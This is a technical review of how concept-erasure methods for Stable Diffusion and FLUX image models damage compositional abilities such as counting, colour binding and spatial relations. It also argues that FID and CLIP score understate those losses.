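| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | −21.2% | −35.7% | not tested |

Whether STEREO or AdvUnlearn does more damage depends on the benchmark. STEREO loses twice as much as AdvUnlearn on the GenEval average, but AdvUnlearn loses twice as much as STEREO on TIFA and three times as much on T2I-CompBench++. Three of the four tasks in the GenEval average name only one kind of object, and AdvUnlearn does well on those. On colours, it scores 72.9, compared with 73.4 for the base model and 60.4 for STEREO.

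AdvUnlearn seems to get worse as prompts become more detailed. The supplement to Yousaf and colleagues' paper includes a test, judged by GPT-4o, on 100 prompts from DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long descriptions. The prompts averaged 66 words. The base model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, STEREO 44.7, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. Relative to the base model, DES loses 21%, compared with 6% on TIFA, and AdvUnlearn loses 39%, compared with 17%. The sample is small and the judge is different from TIFA's, but the gaps are large. Someone who plans to use an erased model with long prompts shouldn't rely on GenEval alone.

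### The same method in different papers

Both teams tested RECE, MACE and AdvUnlearn on T2I-CompBench++, and MACE and AdvUnlearn on GenEval. The next table compares the average losses. The GenEval figures cover the four tasks both papers report: single objects, two objects, colours and counting.

| Method and benchmark | Komaei Koma and colleagues | Yousaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RECE, T2I-CompBench++ | −5% | −7% |
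| AdvUnlearn, T2I-CompBench++ | −37% | −38% |
| AdvUnlearn, GenEval | −10% | −11% |
| MACE, T2I-CompBench++ | −17% | −35% |
| MACE, GenEval | −15% | −40% |

RECE and AdvUnlearn have nearly the same results in both papers, so the two teams' testing can't be very different. MACE loses more than twice as much in one paper as in the other on both benchmarks. This fits the suspicion from the two-object counts that the teams tested different MACE models. Yousaf and colleagues used published weights for the methods they compared, and Komaei Koma and colleagues don't say where theirs came from. MACE's ImageReward score also depended heavily on how much it had to erase, so a different list of words could produce a gap this large.

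SalUn may be a similar case. It collapses in Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests, where it does far worse than AdvUnlearn. But Chen and colleagues' SalUn models kept a much higher ImageReward than their AdvUnlearn model, which is hard to reconcile with a model that has collapsed into drawing brick walls. SalUn's damage grew with the number of training images, so the collapsed version may just have been trained more harshly.

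A loss of 15% or 40% therefore describes one particular set of weights, not MACE in general.

### Does stronger erasure cost more composition?

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that there is a consistent trade-off in which strong erasure damages composition and methods that preserve composition often fail to erase reliably. Their results support this only in part. The four methods that lost more than a third of their T2I-CompBench++ score did all remove 100% of the nudity, and SPM kept its scores but removed only 59%.

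Methods that removed more nudity did not always lose more skill. ACE removed 99.5% of the nudity and its average score didn't change. ResAlign-u removed all the nudity and its average score fell by 3%. MACE and RACE removed less than either, but their average scores fell by about 15%. FMN had the worst trade-off. It removed only 32% of the nudity, but its score still fell by 15% on colour and 22% on two objects.

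Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation between nudity removed and average score lost is about 0.33, where 1 would mean that methods that removed more nudity always lost more of their average score. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in five.

ACE is the best counterexample, but it has losses that aren't visible in the average. It lost 31% on 2D spatial relations and 15% on the rewritten I2P prompts about people. Neither team tested ACE against adversarial prompts, so we don't know whether its erasure would withstand them.

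This is an important gap, because the trade-off is much clearer when we compare composition with resistance to attack. Yousaf and colleagues' supplement lists the average success of four sets of adversarial prompts against methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and six of these methods also appear in the T2I-CompBench++ results above:

| Method | Attacks that succeed | T2I-CompBench++, average |
|---|---|---|
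| SPM | 65% | 0% |
| SAFREE | 44% | −8% |
| UCE | 24% | +1% |
| ESD | 15% | −11% |
| SalUn | 3% | −48% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1% | −37% |

The two columns come from different papers and slightly different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But scores dropped a lot for the methods that adversarial prompts rarely get past, and the methods that kept their scores are easy to attack.

DES and SAGE don't follow this pattern. Attacks succeed against each only about 1% of the time, while DES loses 6% on TIFA and SAGE 1%. SafeCLIP did badly on both counts, letting 38% of the prompts through and losing 21% on TIFA. The trade-off therefore seems to come from how particular methods work, and it looks avoidable.

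SAGE's result needs independent confirmation because only the team that developed it has tested it so far. SAGE also did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7 and 12.2% of attacks still succeeded. AlignGuard, an earlier method, had almost the same TIFA score (75.9), but 36.5% of attacks succeeded against it.

### Erasing objects and artists

Erasing a single object or painter might do less damage to unrelated prompts than erasing a broad concept like nudity, but it can do a lot of damage to related ones. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts in related groups. Some groups contain objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger, and others contain artists with similar styles or things that go together, such as the sun and the moon. The tester erases one concept, then generates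 ten images for each prompt about the others.

The first three columns of the table give the share of these images in which CLIP recognises the right concept. The last column uses Gecko, the question-answering method, with Gemini 1.5 writing and answering the questions. This column covers the erasure of cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh.

| Model | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Things that go together | Gecko, prompts without the erased concept |
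|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 | 77.6 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 | 74.3 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 | 67.9 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 | – |
| RECELER | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 |

RECELER and ESD do only moderate damage to composition when they erase nudity, but they remove much of a model's ability to generate concepts similar to the erased one. After RECELER erases an artist, CLIP recognises similar artists in 23% of the images, down from 69%.

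The first three columns only measure whether the right thing is recognisable, so they don't measure composition. Gecko's questions also cover the rest of the prompt. The Gecko losses for all three methods are statistically significant, and the differences between methods are fairly large.

Amara and colleagues also report how often question answering detected the expected object in images generated from prompts about similar-looking things. The base model scored 89.0%, AdvUnlearn 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%. MACE seems to score lower mainly because it leaves the animal out. In one example, after MACE had erased "cat", the image shows the rocky landscape and blue sky that the prompt asked for, but no tiger. AdvUnlearn kept the object more often than UCE did but lost almost three times as much overall. If similar-looking objects are typical of the rest, much of AdvUnlearn's loss must come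 from other parts of the prompt.

UCE has the best scores in the table, but it still made images worse. Amara and colleagues used RAHF, a model trained on detailed human feedback, to score how free the images were of visible faults. After UCE erased "cat", the score for related images fell from 87.7 to 72.4, about as far as with MACE and AdvUnlearn. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images from the base model and UCE's model. They preferred the base model for overall quality and for having fewer distortions, but were closer to neutral on how well the images matched the text. UCE may therefore reduce image quality more than it reduces the model's ability to follow a prompt.

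### Attributes that move to another object

An erased object's attributes sometimes end up on another object in the prompt, which is called attribute leakage. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) measures this with the SEE benchmark, which combines each of 79 kinds of COCO object with three sizes, three colours and three materials. The leakage prompts name the erased object with an attribute and then an object the model should keep, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. If "couch" has been erased and the plant comes out blue, the attribute has leaked.

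The table shows results for six methods, with CLIP as the judge. Three VQA models gave similar figures. The middle column is from a separate test of how often the erased models still draw concepts they should have kept.

| Model | Concepts to keep are drawn | Attribute appears on the kept object |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 55.5% | 58.9% |
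| AdvUnlearn | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 53.3% | 61.1% |

The base model already gives the attribute to the wrong object about a third of the time. After erasure, this leakage rises by 17 to 26 percentage points, making it 1.5 to 1.7 times as common.

Avoiding leakage is a different skill from binding attributes on ordinary prompts. SPM leaks the most of any method in the table, although it lost almost none of its colour or texture score after erasing nudity. AdvUnlearn, which lost about half of both scores, leaks about as much. Part of the increase may happen with any method that removes an object but not its adjective. When the couch disappears, the word "blue" is still in the prompt, and only the plant is left for it to describe. This could be checked by generating images of "an image of a blue and a potted plant" with the base model. If the plant came out blue just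 as often, the leftover word would be enough to explain the leakage, without assuming any damage to binding.

The middle column is harder to believe. UCE drops from 92% to 67%, although in EraseBench it loses only two or three points on similar-looking objects and things that go together, which should be the hardest to keep. SPM drops to 53%, but after erasing nudity it drew single objects as reliably as the base model. Saha and colleagues find that concepts close to the target are damaged most, as we would expect from EraseBench, but the difference between the two benchmarks remains unexplained. They also say they exclude fine-tuning methods, even though they test ESD and AdvUnlearn, and both are.

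Other evidence suggests that naming the erased concept in a prompt disturbs the rest of the image. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested 11 methods on 18 concepts. They gave the base model and the erased model the same prompt, had GPT-4o describe both images, and compared the descriptions. Many methods scored poorly when the erased concept was an object. However, an image scores zero if the erased object is still in it, so a low score can mean either that the erasure failed or that it damaged the rest of the image.

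### Newer models

These structured tests have only been run on models up to Stable Diffusion 2.1. On that version, SAGE and AlignGuard each lost about 4% on TIFA, and Saha and colleagues reported side effects similar to those on version 1.4. FLUX has a transformer instead of a U-Net and a T5 text encoder alongside CLIP. It is trained by flow matching, which teaches the model the direction from noise towards an image. Methods built for Stable Diffusion therefore need adapting before they run on FLUX.

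Three papers propose erasure methods for FLUX. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains the model with rewards for leaving out the target. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several models that each erase one concept into a single model that erases them all. *Differential Vector Erasure* (DVE; Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the sampling direction when it points towards the target. All three papers list FID, CLIP score and classifier accuracy as their measures of what the model keeps, none of which tests counting, positions or binding.

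The classifier results still show large differences. *FlowErase-RL* reports how often other objects still appear after one object is erased from FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model. The rate is 98.1% for its own method, 71.7% for EraseAnything (which trains small adapters), 55.4% for ESD and 19.4% for DVE. ESD's model also drew the erased object 54.8% of the time, so it suppressed the other objects about as much as the erased one. There is no figure for the unedited model.

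DVE's result may partly reflect the test settings. Zhang and colleagues set up DVE for FLUX.1-dev with 28 steps and a guidance scale of 3.5, while the *FlowErase-RL* test used Schnell with 12 steps and a scale of 1.0.

*FlowErase-RL* also reports that erasing nudity raised FLUX's CLIP score from 31.33 to 32.57. But the training rewards images for high CLIP similarity to their prompts, so the higher score isn't independent evidence that the model follows prompts better.

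Structured tests are most needed when several concepts are erased at once. Sun and colleagues erased 12 concepts together, including nudity, some artists' styles and some objects. With the method from *FlowErase-RL*, FID rose from 21.98 to 64.74, a sign of serious damage. With their own method it was 21.11, slightly better than the unedited model. We can't tell from that score whether the edited model can still draw three dogs, or a banana and a dog in the right colours. Running GenEval 2 on the unedited and edited models would be a good way to find out.

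## Whether FID and CLIP score would have caught the losses

Most erasure papers measure what a model keeps with FID and CLIP score. Yousaf and colleagues argue that both hide compositional damage, creating an "illusion of high utility". Four studies report at least one of the two next to structured or preference scores, and their results support this claim for FID but only partly for CLIP score. Averaged over many images, CLIP score ranks erased models in nearly the same order as the structured scores do, but it makes the losses look small and doesn't show which skills got worse.

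### Losses that FID misses

In the table, lower is better for FID and higher is better for the other scores. The violence row again uses SPM in place of the base model, whose scores Chen and colleagues don't report.

| Erased model | Study | FID | CLIP score | Structured or preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, nudity | Yousaf and colleagues | 17.23 → 16.23 | 26.5 → 25.5 | TIFA: 76.3 → 71.6 |
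| AdvUnlearn, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 17.87 → 18.48 | 0.247 → 0.189 | T2I-CompBench++: 0.321 → 0.203 |
| EAP, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 17.87 → 17.46 | 0.247 → 0.233 | 2D spatial relations: 0.117 → 0.070 |
| MACE, celebrities | Moon and colleagues | 13.20 → 12.98 | not reported | ImageReward: 0.172 → 0.010 |
| MACE, violence | Chen and colleagues | 19.35 → 17.54 | 26.26 → 24.09 | ImageReward: 0.09 → −0.57 |

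FID improved in four of the five cases even though the model got worse. EAP had the best FID of the 17 methods Komaei Koma and colleagues tested, but it lost 40% of its score on 2D spatial relations. AdvUnlearn's FID worsened by only 3%, while its T2I-CompBench++ average fell by 37%. CLIP score fell in every case where the study reported it.

FID can also make a less damaged model look worse. When Chen and colleagues erased all 14 unsafe keywords, ESD-u had a much better FID than medium-strength SLD (17.77 against 24.02) but a worse ImageReward (−0.30 against 0.02). CLIP score was also better for SLD (25.47 against 24.70). In Yousaf and colleagues' results, FID is worse for SLD (21.85) than for AdvUnlearn (20.67), although SLD lost 2.4 points on TIFA and AdvUnlearn lost 13.2.

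Chen and colleagues also report LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. It is even less informative, staying between 0.46 and 0.50 in every setting they tested, including the ones that ruined the model.

### Why FID can improve when a model gets worse

FID measures how far the generated images are from real photographs. For a single image feature, the formula reduces to

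$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the spread of that feature in each set of images. Suppose the photographs average 0 and the base model's images average 4, with equal spreads. The distance is 16. An erasure that moves the average to 3.5 lowers it to 12.25, and one that moves the average to 4.5 raises it to 20.25. Both erasures changed the images by the same amount, but one appears to have improved the model.

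Stable Diffusion's images differ from COCO photographs in ways that have little to do with the prompt, such as lighting and polish. An erasure that happens to make the images plainer could therefore improve FID even as the model gets worse at following prompts. If the prompt describes a brown dog and a banana, and the model draws a convincing dog but no banana, the picture still looks like a photograph.

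The spread term helps explain why FID detects collapsed models. A model that draws a brick wall for every prompt produces images that are far less varied than those in a photo collection. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests, FID is 22.97 for SalUn, 49.49 for Scissorhands and 73.11 for EraseDiff, while the other 14 methods all lie between 17.46 and 19.10.

Moon and colleagues also calculate FID-SD, which measures the distance to the base model's images instead of to real photographs. The base model's FID-SD is zero, so no erased model can score better. The results below are averages over all their concepts.

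| Model | FID | FID-SD |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.20 | 0 |
| MACE | 13.31 | 4.56 |
| AC | 13.57 | 3.20 |
| UCE | 13.78 | 3.38 |
| ESD | 14.17 | 4.48 |
| RECELER | 14.99 | 4.87 |
| SLD | 16.20 | 4.48 |
| SA | 26.53 | 21.57 |

MACE ranks first of the seven methods on FID but fifth on FID-SD. It also ranks fifth on ImageReward when the unsafe-content models are left out. FID-SD is better for comparing a model before and after erasure, but both damage and harmless style changes raise it, and it doesn't measure whether images match the prompt.

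### CLIP score ranks the models well

Yousaf and colleagues' main table gives all three scores for ten models:

| Model | TIFA | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| SLD | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 |
| MACE | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 |
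| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 22.4 | 32.31 |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 |

CLIP score ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES. This weakens the paper's case for grouping CLIP score with FID as a misleading metric. With CLIP score, the "illusion" comes from treating a one-point drop as negligible.

Two other studies allow the same comparison. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the published scores, where 1 means both scores rank the models in the same order. Lower FID counts as better.

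| Study | Compared with | Models | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yousaf and colleagues | TIFA | 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Yousaf and colleagues | GenEval, four tasks | 10 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | T2I-CompBench++ | 17 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | T2I-CompBench++, without the three collapsed models | 14 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageReward, nudity erasures | 13 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

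(The last row uses the one-keyword versions and, for methods trained on images, the versions with 200 images.)

In every row, CLIP score correlates with the other scores more strongly than FID does. Its correlation with GenEval is about as strong as TIFA's, which is 0.92 on the same ten models. Without the three collapsed models, FID's correlation with T2I-CompBench++ is so weak that chance would produce one at least as strong about a third of the time.

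The comparison with T2I-CompBench++ slightly favours CLIP score, because one of the benchmark's eight categories appears to be a CLIP score. The sets of models are also small, and the models in them differ a lot in how badly they are damaged, which makes them easier to rank.

### How a metric can be wrong about an image and right about a model

Yousaf and colleagues show images in which the erased model got a bird's yellow beak wrong, or the colours and number of some vases. These images had higher CLIP scores than the correct ones. This doesn't conflict with the rankings, because a model's score is an average over thousands of images.

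Suppose that leaving out an object lowers an image's CLIP score by 4 points on average, and that scores also vary between images with a standard deviation of 3 points for unrelated reasons. An image missing the object will then often score higher than one that includes it. But if an erased model leaves out an object in 30% of its images, its average score falls by 1.2 points. With 10,000 images per model, the standard error of the difference between the models' averages is only about 0.04, so the drop is easy to detect.

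CLIP score can catch only damage that lowers it, and it is much more sensitive to missing objects than to wrong counts or positions. The rankings probably agree so well because erased models mostly fail by leaving things out. A method that damaged only counting could keep its CLIP score, and we can't tell from these studies how often that happens because none includes a clear example.

The choice of prompts also affects how much loss CLIP score detects. Komaei Koma and colleagues calculated CLIP scores on neutral prompts from Six-CD, an erasure benchmark, choosing prompts close in meaning to the erased content. ResAlign-s lost 15% of its CLIP score on these prompts but only 6% of its T2I-CompBench++ average. The 15% drop is consistent with its large loss on the rewritten I2P prompts.

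### What CLIP score hides

CLIP scores move within a narrow range. Chen and colleagues' MACE model with 14 keywords erased still had a CLIP score of 16.39, despite an ImageReward of −1.88. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 26.5 on similar captions, so the usable range is only about ten points, or a little more if the floor is lower. AdvUnlearn's fall from 26.5 to 23.9 is 10% of the base score but about a quarter of that range.

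In Yousaf and colleagues' table, a loss of one CLIP point goes with a loss of two to five TIFA points, excluding SAGE, whose loss of 0.1 is too small to include. DES lost one CLIP point, which looks minor, but it also lost 4.7 TIFA points.

The average also doesn't show which skill a model has lost. In Yousaf and colleagues' tests, AdvUnlearn and MACE have almost the same CLIP score and TIFA averages within half a point of each other, but AdvUnlearn is worse at counting and MACE is far worse at colours. MACE scores only 36.4 on GenEval's colour task, about half of AdvUnlearn's score. Only the category scores show that MACE is better for someone who needs the right number of objects and AdvUnlearn is better for someone who needs the right colours.

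FID and CLIP score also miss small differences between versions of one method. Yousaf and colleagues report SAGE's scores with each of its two added training terms alone and with both. Choosing among these three versions by FID alone would select the one with an FID of 15.74, which has the lowest TIFA score (74.5). The version with the best CLIP score (26.4) gets 75.4 on TIFA, slightly below the 76.0 of the version with a CLIP score of 26.2. These gaps may be partly noise in TIFA.

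### What recent papers report

Recent papers have mostly kept the old metrics. *GrOCE* (2025) and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) both use CLIP score to check that the target is gone and FID to check that other concepts survive. A typical test erases Snoopy and then calculates FID for images of Pikachu. These tests measure preservation only with FID, the weaker metric, and they test concepts one at a time.

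*ActErase* (2026) reports FID and CLIP score on COCO captions and treats its lower FID as a sign of better image quality. The MACE results show why a lower FID isn't good evidence of that.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measures general ability by average CLIP score. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, its method, CeFlune, lowers the score from 25.75 to 24.57, and STEREO lowers it to 24.74. The paper says both balance erasure and preservation well. But in Yousaf and colleagues' tests, STEREO halved GenEval's two-object score while losing only 1.9 CLIP points. The two papers may have used different prompts and STEREO models, so CeFlune's loss of 1.2 points doesn't prove similar damage, but it is large enough to need a structured test. CLIP score did reveal the damage done by SAeUron, a method based on sparse autoencoders, which erased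 every target in the same comparison but lowered the score to 14.07.

The benchmark *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) also uses CLIP score to measure prompt-following and FID to measure image quality, and combines them with safety and robustness to later fine-tuning into one score. It divides each CLIP score by that of unedited Stable Diffusion 3, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. EraseDiff still gets 0.593 for prompt-following and Scissorhands 0.700, although both drew a single named object in only about 5% of images in Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests. The scale in effect starts somewhere above 0.5 instead of at 0, which makes the differences between usable methods look tiny. ESD, SPM, UCE and RECE all score between 0.963 and 0.980.

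Some older evaluations used poorly suited prompts as well as coarse metrics. According to Yousaf and colleagues' survey of 12 methods, STEREO's evaluation measured what the model kept on unsafe I2P prompts, for which a changed image may be the intended result of erasure. Nine of the other 11 methods used COCO captions, which seldom depend on exact counts or positions.

Compute requirements don't explain the preference for FID. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026), which introduces an attack that brings erased concepts back, calculates FID and CLIP score from 10,000 images per model. Generating that many on FLUX.1-dev took so much compute that the paper reports these scores for only a few FLUX models. GenEval needs 2,212 images and TIFA 4,081, so either would have taken less than half the generation time.

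### Using the cheap scores as a first screen

CLIP score is worth using for screening many candidates, such as 20 versions of an erasure with different settings. A thousand captions are enough. With the standard deviation of 3 points assumed above, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.13 points, so a loss of half a point would be detectable.

In Yousaf and colleagues' results, every model that lost 1.9 CLIP points or more also lost at least 6 points on TIFA and at least 10% of its GenEval average. A tester can reject a candidate with a CLIP loss this large without running anything else, unless it erases the concept well enough to be worth repairing.

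A small change in FID or CLIP score isn't enough to accept a candidate. RECE lost only 0.5 CLIP points and its FID rose by just 0.28, but its GenEval two-object score fell by 21%. Its average TIFA score fell by only 2%. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests, UCE lost 2.4% of its CLIP score and 24% of its two-object score. Candidates that pass the CLIP screen therefore still need GenEval, starting with the two-object task.

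FID adds little to this screen. A rise of 20 points or more reliably indicates collapse, but CLIP score shows the same collapse with fewer images. Smaller rises may be false alarms, as with SLD, and an improvement is uninformative on its own. If a paper needs FID for comparison with older work, it should also report FID-SD.

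## Why removing one concept disturbs composition, and how it can be kept

Erasing nudity can change how a model handles an unrelated prompt, such as one about a banana and a dog, because harmless and unwanted prompts pass through the same weights. Training that changes the model's response to one tends to change its response to the other. Yousaf and colleagues measured this effect in methods that retrain the text encoder and tested a way to repair it. Researchers offer a similar explanation for methods that edit the U-Net, but with much less evidence.

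### Harmless prompts that crowd together

Yousaf and colleagues compare how the original and retrained encoders arrange a set of harmless prompts. Each prompt $i$ gives one vector $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}$, scaled to length 1. The spread of $B$ prompts is their average squared distance from their mean $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$, and the embedding spread ratio divides the retrained encoder's spread $S_\theta$ by the original's $S_0$:

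$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left\lVert \mathbf{z}^{(i)} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}\right\rVert^2, \qquad R_s = \frac{S_\theta}{S_0}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the prompts have moved closer together, so the U-Net receives more similar inputs for different requests.

The second measure is neighbour overlap, or Jaccard similarity. For each prompt, take its $K$ nearest neighbours under the original encoder, $N_i^{(0)}$, and under the retrained one, $N_i^{(\theta)}$. The overlap is the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either:

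$$J_i = \frac{|N_i^{(0)} \cap N_i^{(\theta)}|}{|N_i^{(0)} \cup N_i^{(\theta)}|}$$

Four prompts drawn as directions on a flat page show how the two measures work. The angles are invented.

| Prompt | Original angle | Angle after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| three golden retrievers | 0° | 0° |
| three dogs | 20° | 20° |
| two golden retrievers | 30° | 65° |
| a cat | 90° | 60° |

The spread falls from 0.30 to 0.21, a ratio of 0.70. With $K = 2$, the neighbours of "three golden retrievers" were the other two dog prompts. Afterwards they are "three dogs" and "a cat". The two sets share one of three distinct neighbours, so the overlap is 1/3.

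On the TIFA prompts, Yousaf and colleagues found these values:

| Method | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 76.3 |
| SAGE | 0.96 | 0.63 | 75.4 |
| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.72 | 0.50 | 63.1 |

They report a similar trend for SafeCLIP and SafeR-CLIP. Within DES, the TIFA categories whose prompts contracted most also lost the most points. Loss has a correlation of −0.86 with spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. Food has the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest loss, 13 points.

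### What the correlations can show

Four methods are too few to establish the cause, since even a perfect ordering would arise by chance one time in 24. The methods also differ in more than geometry. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts and DES doesn't, so this training could lower both AdvUnlearn's spread and its TIFA score without one causing the other. The two methods have almost the same neighbour overlap, yet their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points, so overlap can't explain that gap.

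The comparison within DES is better evidence, because all the categories come from one trained encoder. But TIFA's results table has only 11 categories. If we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.86 runs from about −0.96 to −0.54, which is too wide to say whether spread or overlap matters more. Food is an extreme point, which can strengthen a correlation considerably. Scores in some categories also had less room to fall, such as spatial questions, on which the base model scored only 52.9.

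The vectors in this analysis represent whole prompts, while the U-Net receives one vector per token. Crowding could plausibly make "two" and "three" harder to tell apart, but the measure doesn't show whether "green" is still linked to "banana".

Not all distortion is harmful. SAGE keeps an overlap of only 0.63, and on 400 harmless prompts the rank correlation between its pairwise distances and the original ones is 0.649, compared with 0.343 for DES. SAGE still loses less than one TIFA point.

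### Why protecting each prompt separately isn't enough

Most methods that retrain the text encoder already try to protect harmless prompts. They add a loss that keeps each one near its old position:

$$L_{\text{util}} = 1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(p_i),\, T_0(p_i)\big)$$

Here $T_0$ is the original encoder, $T_\theta$ the retrained one and $p_i$ a harmless prompt. The loss treats every prompt separately, so it doesn't constrain the distances between them.

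Suppose two prompts start 30° apart and each moves by 10°. Each prompt's cosine similarity with its old position is 0.985, so the loss is only 0.015. But the prompts could now be anywhere from 10° to 50° apart, depending on the directions they moved. Two prompts that differ only in a number probably start close together, so small moves could nearly merge them.

*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025), the retitled version of the DES paper, reports that harmless prompts correlate positively with the "nudity" vector, even those selected for being least like the unsafe prompts. DES therefore adds that vector to each harmless embedding in a second copy of the preservation loss, which protects prompts far from "nudity" more strongly than prompts close to it. This makes erasure easier but weakens protection for harmless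 prompts near the target. It may be one reason why DES damages some subjects more than others, although neither paper tests this.

### SAGE: preserving the arrangement

SAGE keeps the losses of DES and adds two. The first penalises a shrinking spread:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_0 - S_\theta)$$

The penalty is zero when the spread stays the same or grows. When Yousaf and colleagues penalised change in both directions instead, the average success rate of attacks rose from 1.1% to 2.4%. They attribute this to the encoder needing some freedom to rearrange prompts while it learns to avoid unsafe content.

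The second loss preserves local structure. For each harmless prompt, it takes the 15 most similar prompts under the original encoder and compares the cosines of those pairs before and after:

$$L_{\text{structure}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} a\,\tilde b$$

The sum covers all $n$ neighbouring pairs. For each pair, $a$ and $\tilde b$ are the old and new cosines, each standardised across the pairs to mean 0 and variance 1. The average product of two standardised quantities is their correlation, so this loss is lowest when the pairs that used to be most similar are still the most similar.

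A correlation doesn't change if every cosine rises by the same amount, so the structure loss alone would allow all the neighbours to crowd together evenly. The spread loss penalises this crowding, but on its own it would allow prompts to swap places.

The tilde means that SAGE adds the original "nudity" vector to every retrained embedding before calculating the new cosines. Restoring the old neighbourhoods exactly could also restore their links with nudity. After the addition, the encoder can match the old arrangement only if its output compensates for the added vector, which presumably pushes harmless prompts away from the nudity direction. Without this step, the success rate of attacks rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and for one attack, Ring-A-Bell, from 2.8% to 14.0%, while CLIP score rose by only 0.1.

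Yousaf and colleagues then tested the two additions separately:

| Terms added to DES | TIFA | CLIP score | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| Spread | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1% |
| Structure | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7% |
| Both | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

This is much better evidence than the correlations, because the training data and the erasure loss stayed the same. Either term alone recovers more than half of the TIFA score that DES lost, and adding the spread term to the structure term doesn't improve TIFA further.

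The reason to use both is that they keep the attack rate lower, but the difference is tiny. On SneakyPrompt's 124 attack prompts, the rates of 1.6% and 0.8% correspond to two successful attacks and one. Every run used the same seed, 42, so the table doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

The ablation doesn't fully establish that geometry is the cause. Both terms also discourage the encoder from changing much, and that alone might protect composition. A useful control, missing from the published ablations, would be DES with a stronger version of its ordinary preservation loss, adjusted until attacks succeed as often as they do against SAGE. If SAGE still scored higher on TIFA, the relations between prompts would probably explain the difference.

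SAGE also lowers CLIP score more when it has to erase more. When Yousaf and colleagues extended it to violence and other unsafe categories on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 26.5 to 24.9, compared with a drop of only 0.1 in the nudity test on version 1.4. They don't report TIFA for the broader erasure, although a CLIP loss this large makes a structured test necessary.

### Edits to the U-Net

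The spread ratio can't explain the damage that UCE and MACE do. Neither method changes the text encoder, so both have a spread ratio and an overlap of exactly 1, yet MACE loses 18% on TIFA and UCE loses 24% on GenEval's two-object task.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute such losses to shared representations. In their account, concepts have no separate compartments in the model but overlap in the cross-attention layers, so an edit aimed at one concept disturbs others. A simplified version of the edit shows how this could happen. Suppose that the output for the erased word, whose vector is $u$, has to change by $d$. The smallest change to a cross-attention matrix that achieves this, and its effect on any other vector $c$, are

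$$\Delta W = \frac{d\,u^{\top}}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta W\, c = \frac{u \cdot c}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, d$$

A vector at right angles to $u$ doesn't change. One of the same length with a cosine of 0.2 to $u$ gets a fifth of the change meant for the erased word. UCE's preservation term counteracts this change for the concepts on its protected list.

The explanation fits the finding by Amara and colleagues and Saha and colleagues that erasure does the most damage to concepts close to the target. It also fits the fact that UCE does more damage as its list of words grows. It doesn't obviously explain why a model with nudity erased can still draw a dog or a banana but has trouble drawing both. One possible reason is that the tokens of a prompt compete for each patch of the image through the softmax in cross-attention, so a small change to the keys could switch a patch from the dog to the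 banana. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws both objects in only 35% of images, so a small change may be enough to undo many of its successes.

This is only a guess, and Komaei Koma and colleagues don't test their own explanation directly, since they measure the erased models' images, not their internal representations. A direct test would run the base and erased models from the same noise and measure how much the attention maps for "banana" and "dog" overlap in each. If the maps had merged in the images that lost an object, that would support the explanation.

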